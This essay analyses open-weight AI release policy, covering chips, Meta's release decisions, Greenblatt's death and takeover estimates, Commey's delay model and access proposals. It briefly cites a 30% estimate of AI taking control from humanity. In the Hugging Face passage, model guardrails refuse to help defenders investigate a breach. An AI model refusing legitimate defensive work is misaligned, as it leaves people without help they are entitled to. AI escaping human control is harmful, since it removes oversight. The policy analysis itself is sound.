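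The power that chips confer also depends on the model running on them, a point in favour of publication that Amodei's argument leaves out. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, quotes a warning that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined.

Suppose one developer owns a fifth of the world's AI chips, and its secret model gets ten times as much work out of each chip as anyone else's. Its chips then do 2 units of work (0.2 × 10) while everyone else's do 0.8, so the developer does 71% of all AI work. If it publishes the weights and the others switch to its model, its share drops to 20%.

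If a university owns one chip in 100,000, the release nearly triples its share, from about 0.0004% to 0.001%, but that share is still negligible.

The tenfold advantage is hypothetical. The real one may be smaller, because open models are only months behind the frontier, though a period of fast automated research could make it larger. But the example shows how Amodei and his critics can both be right. Publication took away the developer's majority but made no practical difference to the university. The power went to the owners of the other 80% of the chips, who in practice are cloud companies, rival developers and states.

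Amodei presents this as a reason to expect little from open weights, but someone worried about coups should find it more encouraging. In Forethought's analysis, the danger peaks when a single actor has a capability and falls when several do, so going from one holder to ten may matter much more than going from ten to ten million. Whether that first step helps depends on who the ten are. A commenter on an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, discussed below, gives the example of North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain one on a large scale. A country like that, with some chips but no model, gains more from a release than almost anyone.

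Governments have started to act as though chips mattered most. After the Fable episode, the British government began assessing how much losing access to American models would harm the country. It says it is addressing the problem with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for AI that Britain controls, according to a report that Kahn relays. Open weights would make such hardware more useful, because a foreign government could not switch them off.

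### Meta closes its best model, then opens one

Whether the public can download a strong American model has depended largely on Meta, which has changed its policy twice. Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", meaning it would not have to depend on a rival's technology. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) recounts that by August 2025 Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls because of "novel safety concerns". OpenAI released an open model that month, partly because it was weaker than OpenAI's closed ones. The essay describes an unspoken consensus forming among companies to release only models that are behind the frontier.

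The essay warns of a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent their digital ploughs from a few companies. Astral Codex Ten uses a similar image, of free yeomen and corporate serfs. The comparison can be taken further than either essay takes it, since a farmer who owns a plough still needs land, just as someone who has a model's weights still needs computing power. Astral Codex Ten comes close to this point in a footnote, which says that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can.

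In April 2026 Meta went through with the change. Quartz (2026) reported that the company kept its new model, Muse Spark, proprietary, was considering offering it to selected partners, and said it hoped to open later versions. Meta was therefore keeping its best model closed when it signed the July letter.

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay arguing that the biggest risk from AI is one company or government having too much control over it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was more worried about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them.

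The larger model, the one that runs on Apple desktops, came out on 15 October. Meta had been able to use it for at least nine weeks by then. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced it under a new name, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it was the promised model.

Meta's return to openness gives American users a strong model that nobody can take back, but it is weak evidence that companies will keep publishing their models. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost Anthropic, and it could close the next one as easily as it closed Muse Spark. As Artzi points out, volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but someone has to pay for the hardware and energy to train a model. If the accusations of distillation are true,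 some open developers have been relying on training that closed developers paid for.

Zuckerberg's plans also support Amodei's point about chips. He wants everybody to have free or affordable access to Meta's AI, with an auction to distribute computing power among paying users. The people with the most money could still buy the most computing power, even though an auction may well keep prices low.

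### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

All this leaves out the deaths a release might cause. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to account for them in June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models at that level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

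The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over many years with no deaths and a few with a great many. Covid killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large, or some chance of something worse than Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year are a yearly loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

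Yet he thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because open weights could help reduce a much larger danger. He put the chance that AI systems would take control from humanity at about 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and retrain strong models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He noted that this awareness also helps against other large risks, such as people using AI to stage a coup.

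Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times 100,000. A year of open releases would therefore save as many lives as it took if it reduced the larger danger by only one part in 16,000. For someone who thinks AI will kill 0.1% of humanity on average, the reduction would have to be one part in 80. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

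The research benefit may also be smaller than Greenblatt assumed. A commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and said researchers mostly worked with small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt wrote that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. He did not campaign for publication, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thought a company that released such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

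Greenblatt considers only one way that release affects the risk of coups, which is through public awareness. He leaves out the benefit claimed by the self-defeat objection, that release takes an exclusive advantage away from its holder. He also expected to oppose open weights once models could speed up algorithmic progress by about half. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models had probably passed that point by the autumn of 2026. So on Greenblatt's view, release becomes harmful at about the stage when a developer's private lead in research becomes most worrying.

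### The part of the objection that survives

If weights give little power without chips, then withholding them doesn't disarm the public, and that part of the self-defeat objection fails. Most people could not have used a frontier model's weights to compete with its developer, so they lose less than the objection implies. They do lose independence, because they have to use the model on the developer's terms and can't keep a copy.

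The objection still applies to the developer's largest rivals, which, as with Mythos, have the chips and may lack only the model. Withholding the weights keeps the developer ahead of the only organisations strong enough to stop it. Publishing them would let those rivals catch up, but it would also let hostile states with chips do the same. This claim is narrower than Howard's, because he hoped that everybody would have the means to defend themselves.

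It also weakens the case for publication as the remedy, because a capability that has to reach only ten or twenty organisations doesn't have to be public. A developer could license the weights to several rivals under security requirements, or a regulator could require it to. Criminals, who need few chips for an attack, need a public download far more than Google or Amazon, which can get the weights by contract.

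Strategic advice is the main exception. Running just a few copies of a model provides most of the value, so publishing one that gives good strategic advice could help a newspaper, a court or a small party against a government with a hundred thousand chips.

For capabilities that need many copies of a model, whoever controls the supply of chips has more influence over how power is distributed than whoever decides whether to release the weights. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian governments. That might prevent the outcome he fears most, but it would also leave more of the world's computing power with a handful of American companies, including his own.

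## A mathematical model of whom withholding delays

Withholding a model delays some people longer than others. A state's hackers might steal the weights or build something similar, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait until another developer publishes a comparable model. Commey (2026) models this difference in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* If sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding delays the defenders longer.

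The paper came out in July 2026, and Commey revised it in October. It deals with outsiders who misuse a model, mainly for hacking, and the developer's only role is to decide on the release. But a short addition to the equations can measure how long a developer stays ahead of everyone else, which matters for the self-defeat objection.

### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a developer that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence, and compares four policies by their effect on society as a whole.

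| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only users the developer admits, on its own terms |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at once, the public after a set time |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with default safeguards that users can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with hardly any safeguards |

Sophisticated adversaries have the means to look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Opportunistic adversaries lack those means and mostly attack only when a capable model is easy to get. The defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that keep software secure.

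A substitute is anything good enough for the task in question. A model may be good enough to find flaws in software but not to break into a network on its own.

Each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate, λ, measured per year. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At a rate of 0.70, a defender who is still waiting has about a 0.2% chance of getting a substitute on any given day, however long she has already waited. Because the rate is constant, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years, which is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

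Each λ combines several routes to a substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation, independent development and other developers' releases. If the routes are independent, λ is the sum of their rates.

The baseline rates are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders actually wait, and warns that the lag between a closed model and a comparable open one is not the same as either wait.

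### Who gains access while a developer withholds

Commey's first proposition compares how much access each group gets over time. It discounts later access at a rate ρ (rho), with a baseline value of 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today.

1. Someone who obtains a substitute after T years has it from then on. All of that future access, discounted, is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ.
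2. T varies from case to case. For a group with rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
3. The group's average discounted access is therefore λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).
4. This amount grows with λ, so whichever group finds substitutes faster gets more access.

In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Withholding therefore gives adversaries a small advantage over defenders of 0.18 years, or about two months.

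The second proposition gives the expected capability that immediate release would add by a date H years away. Without the release, a group would still lack the capability with probability e^(−λH). Release makes access certain, so it adds q × e^(−λH), where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders (q = 1), release adds about 0.39 units of expected capability to the adversaries after one year and 0.50 to the defenders. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defense (q = 0.95), so the gains are closer, at 0.43 and 0.47. If the model were more than about 28% more useful to the adversaries than to the defenders, the adversaries would gain more.

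The order also reverses if defenders are faster. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders have a rate of 1.5 and adversaries 0.2, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

Neither proposition by itself is an argument for release. Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero in this account, so release gives them nearly the whole capability, more than it gives either of the other groups.

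The figures of 0.39 and 0.50 depend heavily on the assumption that waits are random. If every adversary waited exactly 1.05 years and every defender exactly 1.43, both groups would still have nothing after one year, and release would add a full unit to each. Three months later, release would add a full unit to the defenders and nothing to the adversaries. Commey suggests that later work try other patterns of waiting.

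The asymmetry also shrinks if attackers and defenders are mostly waiting for the same download. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a close substitute, both groups can download it that day. If the wait is about four months (λ = 3), releasing the original adds only 0.05 units to either group after a year. Opportunists can download the substitute too, so their λ is no longer close to zero, and withholding the original does less to stop them.

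Even then, some defenders will be slower than others. In the equations, every defender under controlled access starts without the model. That is roughly right for the organisations left out of Project Glasswing, but not for a firm that can buy access on the first day. Paying customers can still be refused help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping with the investigation, and Axios reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Commey treats this as a case of controlled access delaying a defender, but the evidence is the company's own account, and nobody has tested how often such refusals happen.

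### The point at which release becomes better

To compare the policies, Commey weighs harms against benefits. A simplified version of the model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability and falls in proportion to the defenders'. Withholding achieves less when adversaries can find substitutes faster, so a higher λ for them always strengthens the case for release relative to withholding.

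If controlled access is better when adversaries can never find a substitute, and release is better when they find one immediately, there is exactly one rate at which the answer changes:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

θ (theta) measures how strong the case for control would be if adversaries had no other route to the capability. It is the advantage of control in that situation, divided by all the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do if they had the capability permanently. If ρ is 0.35 and θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, which corresponds to an average wait of nearly three years. Release is better if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that. If θ is 0.9 instead, the threshold is 3.15, so release is better only if they would find one in less than four months on average.

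There may be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss of control over the weights is harmful enough, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries catch up. Openness is better regardless of that speed if its benefits are large enough.

Open models trailed closed ones by roughly three to ten months in 2026, depending on the test. Commey warns against treating those lags as the time adversaries would have to wait, but if one does, release is better when θ is below about 0.77 for a ten-month lag and 0.92 for a three-month lag. These thresholds seem to favour release, but nobody knows θ, and for a model that could help make a pathogen it might well be above 1, where no threshold exists.

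More people can also improve defence, since maintainers in different countries know different code and languages. Commey's model includes a term for how productive widespread participation is. The threshold is usually lower when participation is more productive.

Removable safeguards can be worth having even though a skilled attacker can strip them out, because casual users may not bother. In the baseline case, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less useful for defence. They help overall if deterring that misuse prevents more harm than the weaker defence allows.

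### What makes a head start useful

In a defender-first window, selected defenders receive the model before the public does. They gain protection only when they have used it to repair their systems, and they have to finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they finish at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

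where λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction on the left is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the rest is the chance that the race ends before the window closes.

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, so defenders take almost five months on average. Their chance of success in a window of 1.72 years is about 72%. If adversaries needed only four months on average, the defenders' chance could not exceed 45%, however long the window lasted. In another example, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months. Defenders then succeed 11% of the time in a one-year window, and hardly more often in an unlimited one. As adversaries get faster, the best length for the window shrinks towards zero.

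Z.ai used a real window of this kind in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week window has a 9% chance of success. For an even chance against adversaries who need six months, defenders would have to finish their repairs in about nineteen days on average. That may be possible for a company that repairs its own servers, but the maintainers who received Project Glasswing's reports were much slower. Z.ai also wanted time to test its own safety controls, so the delay may have been useful even if few partners finished their repairs.

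*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks at the repair race in more detail. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and can also work backwards from a patch that some users haven't installed yet. Because the attacker has fewer steps, the defender falls behind when both have the same model. A head start helps defenders because they have a better model than attackers for a while. For example, Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before a public release.

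Landolt and colleagues find that the defender-first policy is best across the range of capabilities they tried. Those capabilities are estimates from a panel of language models, so the result supports the general idea of a defender-first policy more than it supports any particular length of window.

### What the simulation found

Commey also compared the four policies in a more realistic version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. In the July version of the paper, the defender-first policy did slightly better than safeguarded open weights at the baseline, with controlled access well behind and minimally restricted weights last. The best window lasted 1.72 years, which is oddly long for 2026, when open developers were matching most closed models within months. It is that long because the baseline assumes slow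 adversaries.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of eleven inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. The table shows the share of combinations in which each policy was best, and how two of those shares changed when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges.

| Policy | Original ranges | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.8% | Still the largest share | – |
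| Defender-first window | 32.1% | – | – |
| Controlled access | 15.9% | 6.25% | 30.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 8.2% | 0.6% | 16.6% |

These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, so the 43.8% does not mean that safeguarded release has a 44% chance of being right. Controlled access was best almost five times as often in the wide ranges as in the narrow ones, purely because of where Commey drew the boundaries. In the October version, which varies thirteen inputs, the shares again depend strongly on the ranges.

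The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access was best in less than 1% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38% in the quarter with the most. It was best in 26% of the cases with the slowest adversaries and 11% of those with the fastest. Opportunistic misuse therefore affected the case for withholding more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did, even though the paper's propositions are mostly about the latter.

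### The developer's own lead

The developer in Commey's equations chooses a policy but never uses the model against anyone. Landolt and colleagues state the same assumption, that the lab "does not directly cause harm". Neither paper includes state partners as a group, and both leave out the people the self-defeat objection is about.

Commey acknowledges this omission in the limitations section, which lists surveillance, censorship, sudden withdrawal and political capture among the risks of controlled access that the equations don't represent separately. The model can account for them only through general terms, such as a one-time cost of controlled access, which is zero at the baseline. Even this crude allowance for abuse by the developer makes a considerable difference. When Commey varied the cost in the July simulation, controlled access was best in 24% of cases in the lowest-cost quarter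 and 10% in the highest-cost quarter.

Commey also notes that a developer's commercial interests can lead it to withhold more, or publish more, than would be best for society.

The developer is easy to add to the first proposition. The extension that follows is not in Commey's paper.

The developer has the model from the start, so its discounted access is 1/ρ, the most anyone can have. A group that has to find a substitute gets λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). The difference is the developer's discounted lead over that group:

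1/ρ − λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) = 1/(λ + ρ)

A state partner that receives the model on the first day has the same lead over everyone else.

Commey's discount rate of 0.35 is high for questions about power, because a company that dominates a country two years from now is almost as worrying as one that does so today. The table therefore also uses a rate of 0.05.

| Situation | λ | Average wait | Lead at ρ = 0.05 | Lead at ρ = 0.35 |
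|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others publish close substitutes | 3 | 4 months | 0.33 years | 0.30 years |
| Commey's baseline for defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.33 years | 0.95 years |
| Every developer withholds | 0.2 | 5 years | 4 years | 1.8 years |

The top row corresponds to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI found in the first half of 2026. The rate of 0.2 in the bottom row is a guess at how fast outsiders would obtain a model through theft, leaks or their own work if nobody published anything comparable.

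At ρ = 0.05, the lead is twelve times as long when every developer withholds as when others publish close substitutes. The self-defeat objection is therefore weak against one company that withholds its model while its competitors publish, and strong against a rule that stops every developer from publishing.

The change is also very uneven. Suppose four developers publish strong open-weight models, each adding 0.7 to the rate at which outsiders obtain a substitute, and all other routes add 0.2.

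| Developers still publishing | λ | Lead at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.0 | 0.33 years |
| Three | 2.3 | 0.43 years |
| Two | 1.6 | 0.61 years |
| One | 0.9 | 1.05 years |
| None | 0.2 | 4.00 years |

When the first of the four companies stops publishing its weights, the lead grows by about five weeks. When the last one stops, it grows by almost three years. So each company can truthfully say that its own decision to withhold makes little difference, until only one still publishes.

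In reality the routes are not independent. A single government decision could stop several developers from publishing. A company that keeps its best model for internal use also prevents others from distilling it, which lowers λ and lengthens the lead.

A developer's lead also depends on whom it is measured against. A rival developer with plenty of chips can use an open-weight substitute the day it is released, but a legislature or a newspaper may need another year to find the staff and money to use it. A company could be four months ahead of Google and more than a year ahead of the institutions that are supposed to oversee the company.

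### What the formula cannot show

The formula measures the lead for one fixed model. By the time others match that model, the developer probably has a better one, so a company that stays four months ahead never loses its lead. Private use before release adds to the lead, so Anthropic's 47 days with Mythos 5.2 would turn a four-month lead into one of about five and a half months.

The formula also omits how fast capability grows during the lead. If AI research speeds up as much as Forethought thinks possible, making three years' progress in four months, even the shortest lead in the table could be decisive.

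The formula also doesn't account for what a developer wants to do with its lead, such as seize a government or sell accounting software. Whether the developer abuses that lead depends on its leaders, its internal controls and the law.

Discounted years are a poor measure of coup risk because a coup either succeeds or doesn't. If a plotter needed a full year of exclusive access, a better measure would be the probability that nobody catches up within that year, e^(−λ). This is 5% at λ = 3, 50% at λ = 0.70 and 82% at λ = 0.2. If the plotter needed only a month, the probability would be 78% even at λ = 3, so open-weight competition protects best against plans that take a long time.

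Publishing a model to shorten the developer's lead can also do irreversible harm. The formula does not include the people a published model might help someone kill. Commey's equations do include a term for irreversible losses, but Commey had to choose its size, and the case for withholding a model that could help start a pandemic depends mostly on that number.

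## Proposals between keeping and publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the lead it would keep by withholding them, but also any control over misuse. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer intermediate options, such as sharing the model without its weights, publishing the weights later, or having several states hold them jointly.

To compare the proposals, suppose a company builds Model Q, which can do most of the work of a good AI research team and gives better political advice than any human strategist. It is no more help with biological weapons or hacking than models people can already download. The company is six months ahead of its rivals. Under an ordinary misuse threshold, the company could either publish Model Q or keep it secret and be its only user.

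### Howard's rule for the leader

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Willison (2026) quoted a Twitter thread in which Jeremy Howard proposed an "easy solution" for slowing AI that improves itself. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that this rule would keep the frontier from advancing and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for its own research while hindering other people's.

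Howard argued that a company that calls for slower progress and has the best model should first stop its own staff from using that model. He does not want a slowdown himself and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

The rule directly addresses premise 2 of the self-defeat objection, because the developer would lose the most valuable use of its own model. A developer could also follow the rule while withholding the weights, since Howard asks for access, which the developer could provide through an API with filters against misuse.

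But the frontier would still advance. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 10 on some scale and B's scores 8. B uses A's model to build one that scores 11. B now leads and has to stop, while A uses B's model to build one that scores 12. The two keep taking turns, so neither can get far ahead.

The rule also gives every laboratory a reason to appear to be behind a rival. A company could keep its strongest model secret, let a rival's public model top the rankings, and use both for research.

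### Two kinds of tier

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that the better a developer can show that a model is safe, the more open the model should be. They wrote the paper at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, and most models could stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it under security rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares volunteers' health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox that keeps them from copying its weights.

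They are mainly concerned with pathogens, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not the power of the developer. They ask whether some models will become too dangerous for any safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them", and accept that this may be the safest course. They don't discuss what the developer might do with such a model, so their proposal leaves the objection unanswered for the models where it matters most. Their suggestion that safety institutes work with national security agencies could even strengthen the objection, because those agencies would learn early what the strongest models can do.

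*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators decide who may use which model, preferably with independent evaluators certifying the tiers. Tier 1 consists of small teaching models with open weights. Tier 2 is for research and business, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 contains frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use, with full records and no public download.

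Regulators would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier. The ratings partly reflect power, because the capability tests include persuasion, and a model that works for long periods with authority to act moves towards Tier 3. However, the listed uses of Tier 3 include defence and finance, so many of the organisations likely to qualify are already powerful. Toh and Jain admit that the restrictions concentrate capability "in fewer hands". They say that a broad Tier 2 and access for researchers and auditors would reduce this concentration but not remove it.

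Their mathematics leaves the problem out. They write X for the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download, and require

X ≤ B

where B is a limit that falls as the model becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential. Any breadth below B counts as safe. That is reasonable for a pathogen recipe. But the risk of a coup peaks at a very small X, when one actor has exclusive access. A rule that took power seriously would also need a minimum breadth, A:

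A ≤ X ≤ B

If A is greater than B, keeping the model and sharing it in any way are both too dangerous, so the developer should not build it, or should delete it if it already exists.

### Counting the spread of power as a benefit

The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for companies that publish weights. It lists "diffusion of power" among the benefits of openness, meaning more competition, better access for developing regions, and more people with a say in how AI is governed.

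One proposal sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green models, should release yellow ones only in stages or with restrictions, and should withhold red ones until they have reassessed them. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

Published models reach these lines at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because developers can't control a model once it is published. Developers should therefore test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced group could make by retraining it. The rating also depends on society's defences, so a model rated red today might be rated green once hospitals and software companies are better prepared.

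This sorting depends only on risk, not on how power is spread, so a red model stays with its developer however dangerous that monopoly might be. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, but give no method for doing so. They also note that higher thresholds are acceptable for closed models only if their developers have effective internal governance, which anyone who makes the self-defeat objection doubts.

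The framework leaves out systemic risks on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse than closed release does. This is probably right for concentrated power, but if so, someone should be assessing closed models for that risk.

### Publishing later, or publishing something smaller

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes a gradual release. Selected defenders would first use the model through an API. Others could then retrain it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

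The company decides when to move to the next step, and the last step need not be publication. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify each step. Its main worry about concentration is that expertise in training AI will collect in a few laboratories, but it sets no date by which a model must become public. Such delays vary widely. Commey records 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its full weights, and 11 days for Kimi K3.

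A more promising idea in the same post is to remove dangerous knowledge before training. Much of the biology a weapon-maker needs to know is in particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Tse and colleagues describe this as one of the most durable defences available, because retraining does not easily restore what a model never learned, although users can still supply the missing documents themselves. Political strategy would be much harder to filter out, since it draws on history, psychology and general reasoning, but a developer worried about coups need not remove it. Under Forethought's sharing schedule, nearly everyone could use a model that is good at strategy but lacks knowledge of virology.

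*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues instead for a law requiring a laboratory that deploys a large model to publish a much smaller version, built in a similar way, one to three months later. Researchers could apply much of what they learned from the small model to the large one. This would help people find flaws, but the developer would still have the only strong model. Because the duty starts with deployment, a company that used Model Q only internally might never have to publish anything.

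### Institutions between secrecy and release

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, an essay of June 2026, reject the choice in their title as a false dichotomy. They consider both fears legitimate. Their argument is about who understands the technology:

1. The companies know most about what their models can do, and they also gain from safety rules that keep competitors out.
2. Outside audits don't solve this, because the companies choose the auditors, the scope and how much the public learns.
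3. Policymakers therefore depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate.
4. Open weights are not enough, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model and governments would not accept the publication of the most dangerous ones. Weaker open models would be safe but would leave power where it is.

One essay proposes non-profit institutions that do frontier research themselves, with permanent backing from governments, industry and philanthropists. These would train researchers, advise regulators and arrange secure access to the inner workings of private models. The essay compares this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists also judge it. Even when nuclear weapons programmes were secret, independent scientists understood enough physics to warn the public and oppose government policy.

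This proposal is a good answer to Howard's 2023 worry that companies would know far more about their models than any regulator. It is a weaker answer to the self-defeat objection, because a scientist who understands Model Q can testify against its owner but may not have a comparably powerful model. Funding is also a problem, since Asawa and Gonzalez note that frontier laboratories arguably started with similar aims and changed because research cost so much. Permanent funding might prevent the same change here, but some of it would come from the companies the institutions have to examine.

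### Joint custody by several states

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a multinational body that alone could develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a ban on development by anyone else. That would take the capability away from companies but give it to one very powerful institution.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes, as a work in progress, a version with more internal checks. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Members could train very large models outside the project only with its permission, and only if inspectors could verify that those models would not meaningfully automate AI research. Power is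 a bigger consideration here than in the other schemes, since a main aim is to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence.

The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among its nine founding countries, six of which would have to cooperate to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could operate the kill switches. The switches matter because encryption protects a stored model better than a running one.

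The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to countries that follow the rules. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the need for six founders to agree would be the only check on it.

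*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a looser arrangement, in which an allied project securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. No ally could cut off the others, as the United States did with Fable in June. But each government would have a whole copy within reach and could misuse it at home without asking anyone.

### What happens to Model Q

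| Proposal | Who decides | Who gets Model Q | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard's rule | The leading developer, by agreement | Everyone, possibly only through an API | No frontier AI research |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, following public standards | Probably everyone, by download | No special limit |
| Toh and Jain | Regulators | Vetted organisations | No special limit below a ceiling on capability |
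| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Vetted partners, later perhaps everyone | No special limit |
| Thinking Machines | The developer | Defenders and researchers, then the public | No special limit |
| *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* | The law | Everyone, but only a weaker version | No special limit |
| Asawa and Gonzalez | Left to negotiation | Independent researchers | Better-informed regulators |
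| Forethought | The founding states | Whomever the states approve | The developer works under contract |

The two tiered systems produce opposite results for Model Q. Özcan and colleagues look for misuse by outsiders, which Model Q does little to increase, so they would probably allow publication. Toh and Jain would put it in Tier 3 because of its autonomy. An opposition party could download Model Q under the first system. Under the second, it would have to convince a regulator, perhaps one appointed by the government it opposes, that it had a legitimate need.

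Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, if good political advice counts as large-scale persuasion, Model Q is red and the company keeps the weights. Otherwise, the public may eventually get them.

Most of the proposals take effect only when a developer wants to release something, so a company that keeps Model Q secret avoids them. Howard's rule and the joint project are the main exceptions, because both restrict research itself. Howard's rule would still let the company use Model Q to plan a political campaign, but the company's opponents could use the same model. If somebody could enforce it, Howard's rule would protect best against this company. The joint project would protect better against a single government.

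### Choosing parties who will not collude

Companies still choose many of the trusted parties. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union after talks, and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Countries without such an offer had to wait. ICT4Peace (2026) wants to make access part of any binding agreement on extreme risks, because few states will accept limits on a technology they can't use. Access guaranteed by an agreement would be harder to withdraw than access offered at a company's discretion, but the agreement would have to specify what happens when a member stops being a democracy.

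The parties also have to be independent of one another. In October 2026 the White House and several leading laboratories issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation. A company and a government that write rules together are doing nothing sinister, but they are a weaker check on each other than two parties with opposed interests.

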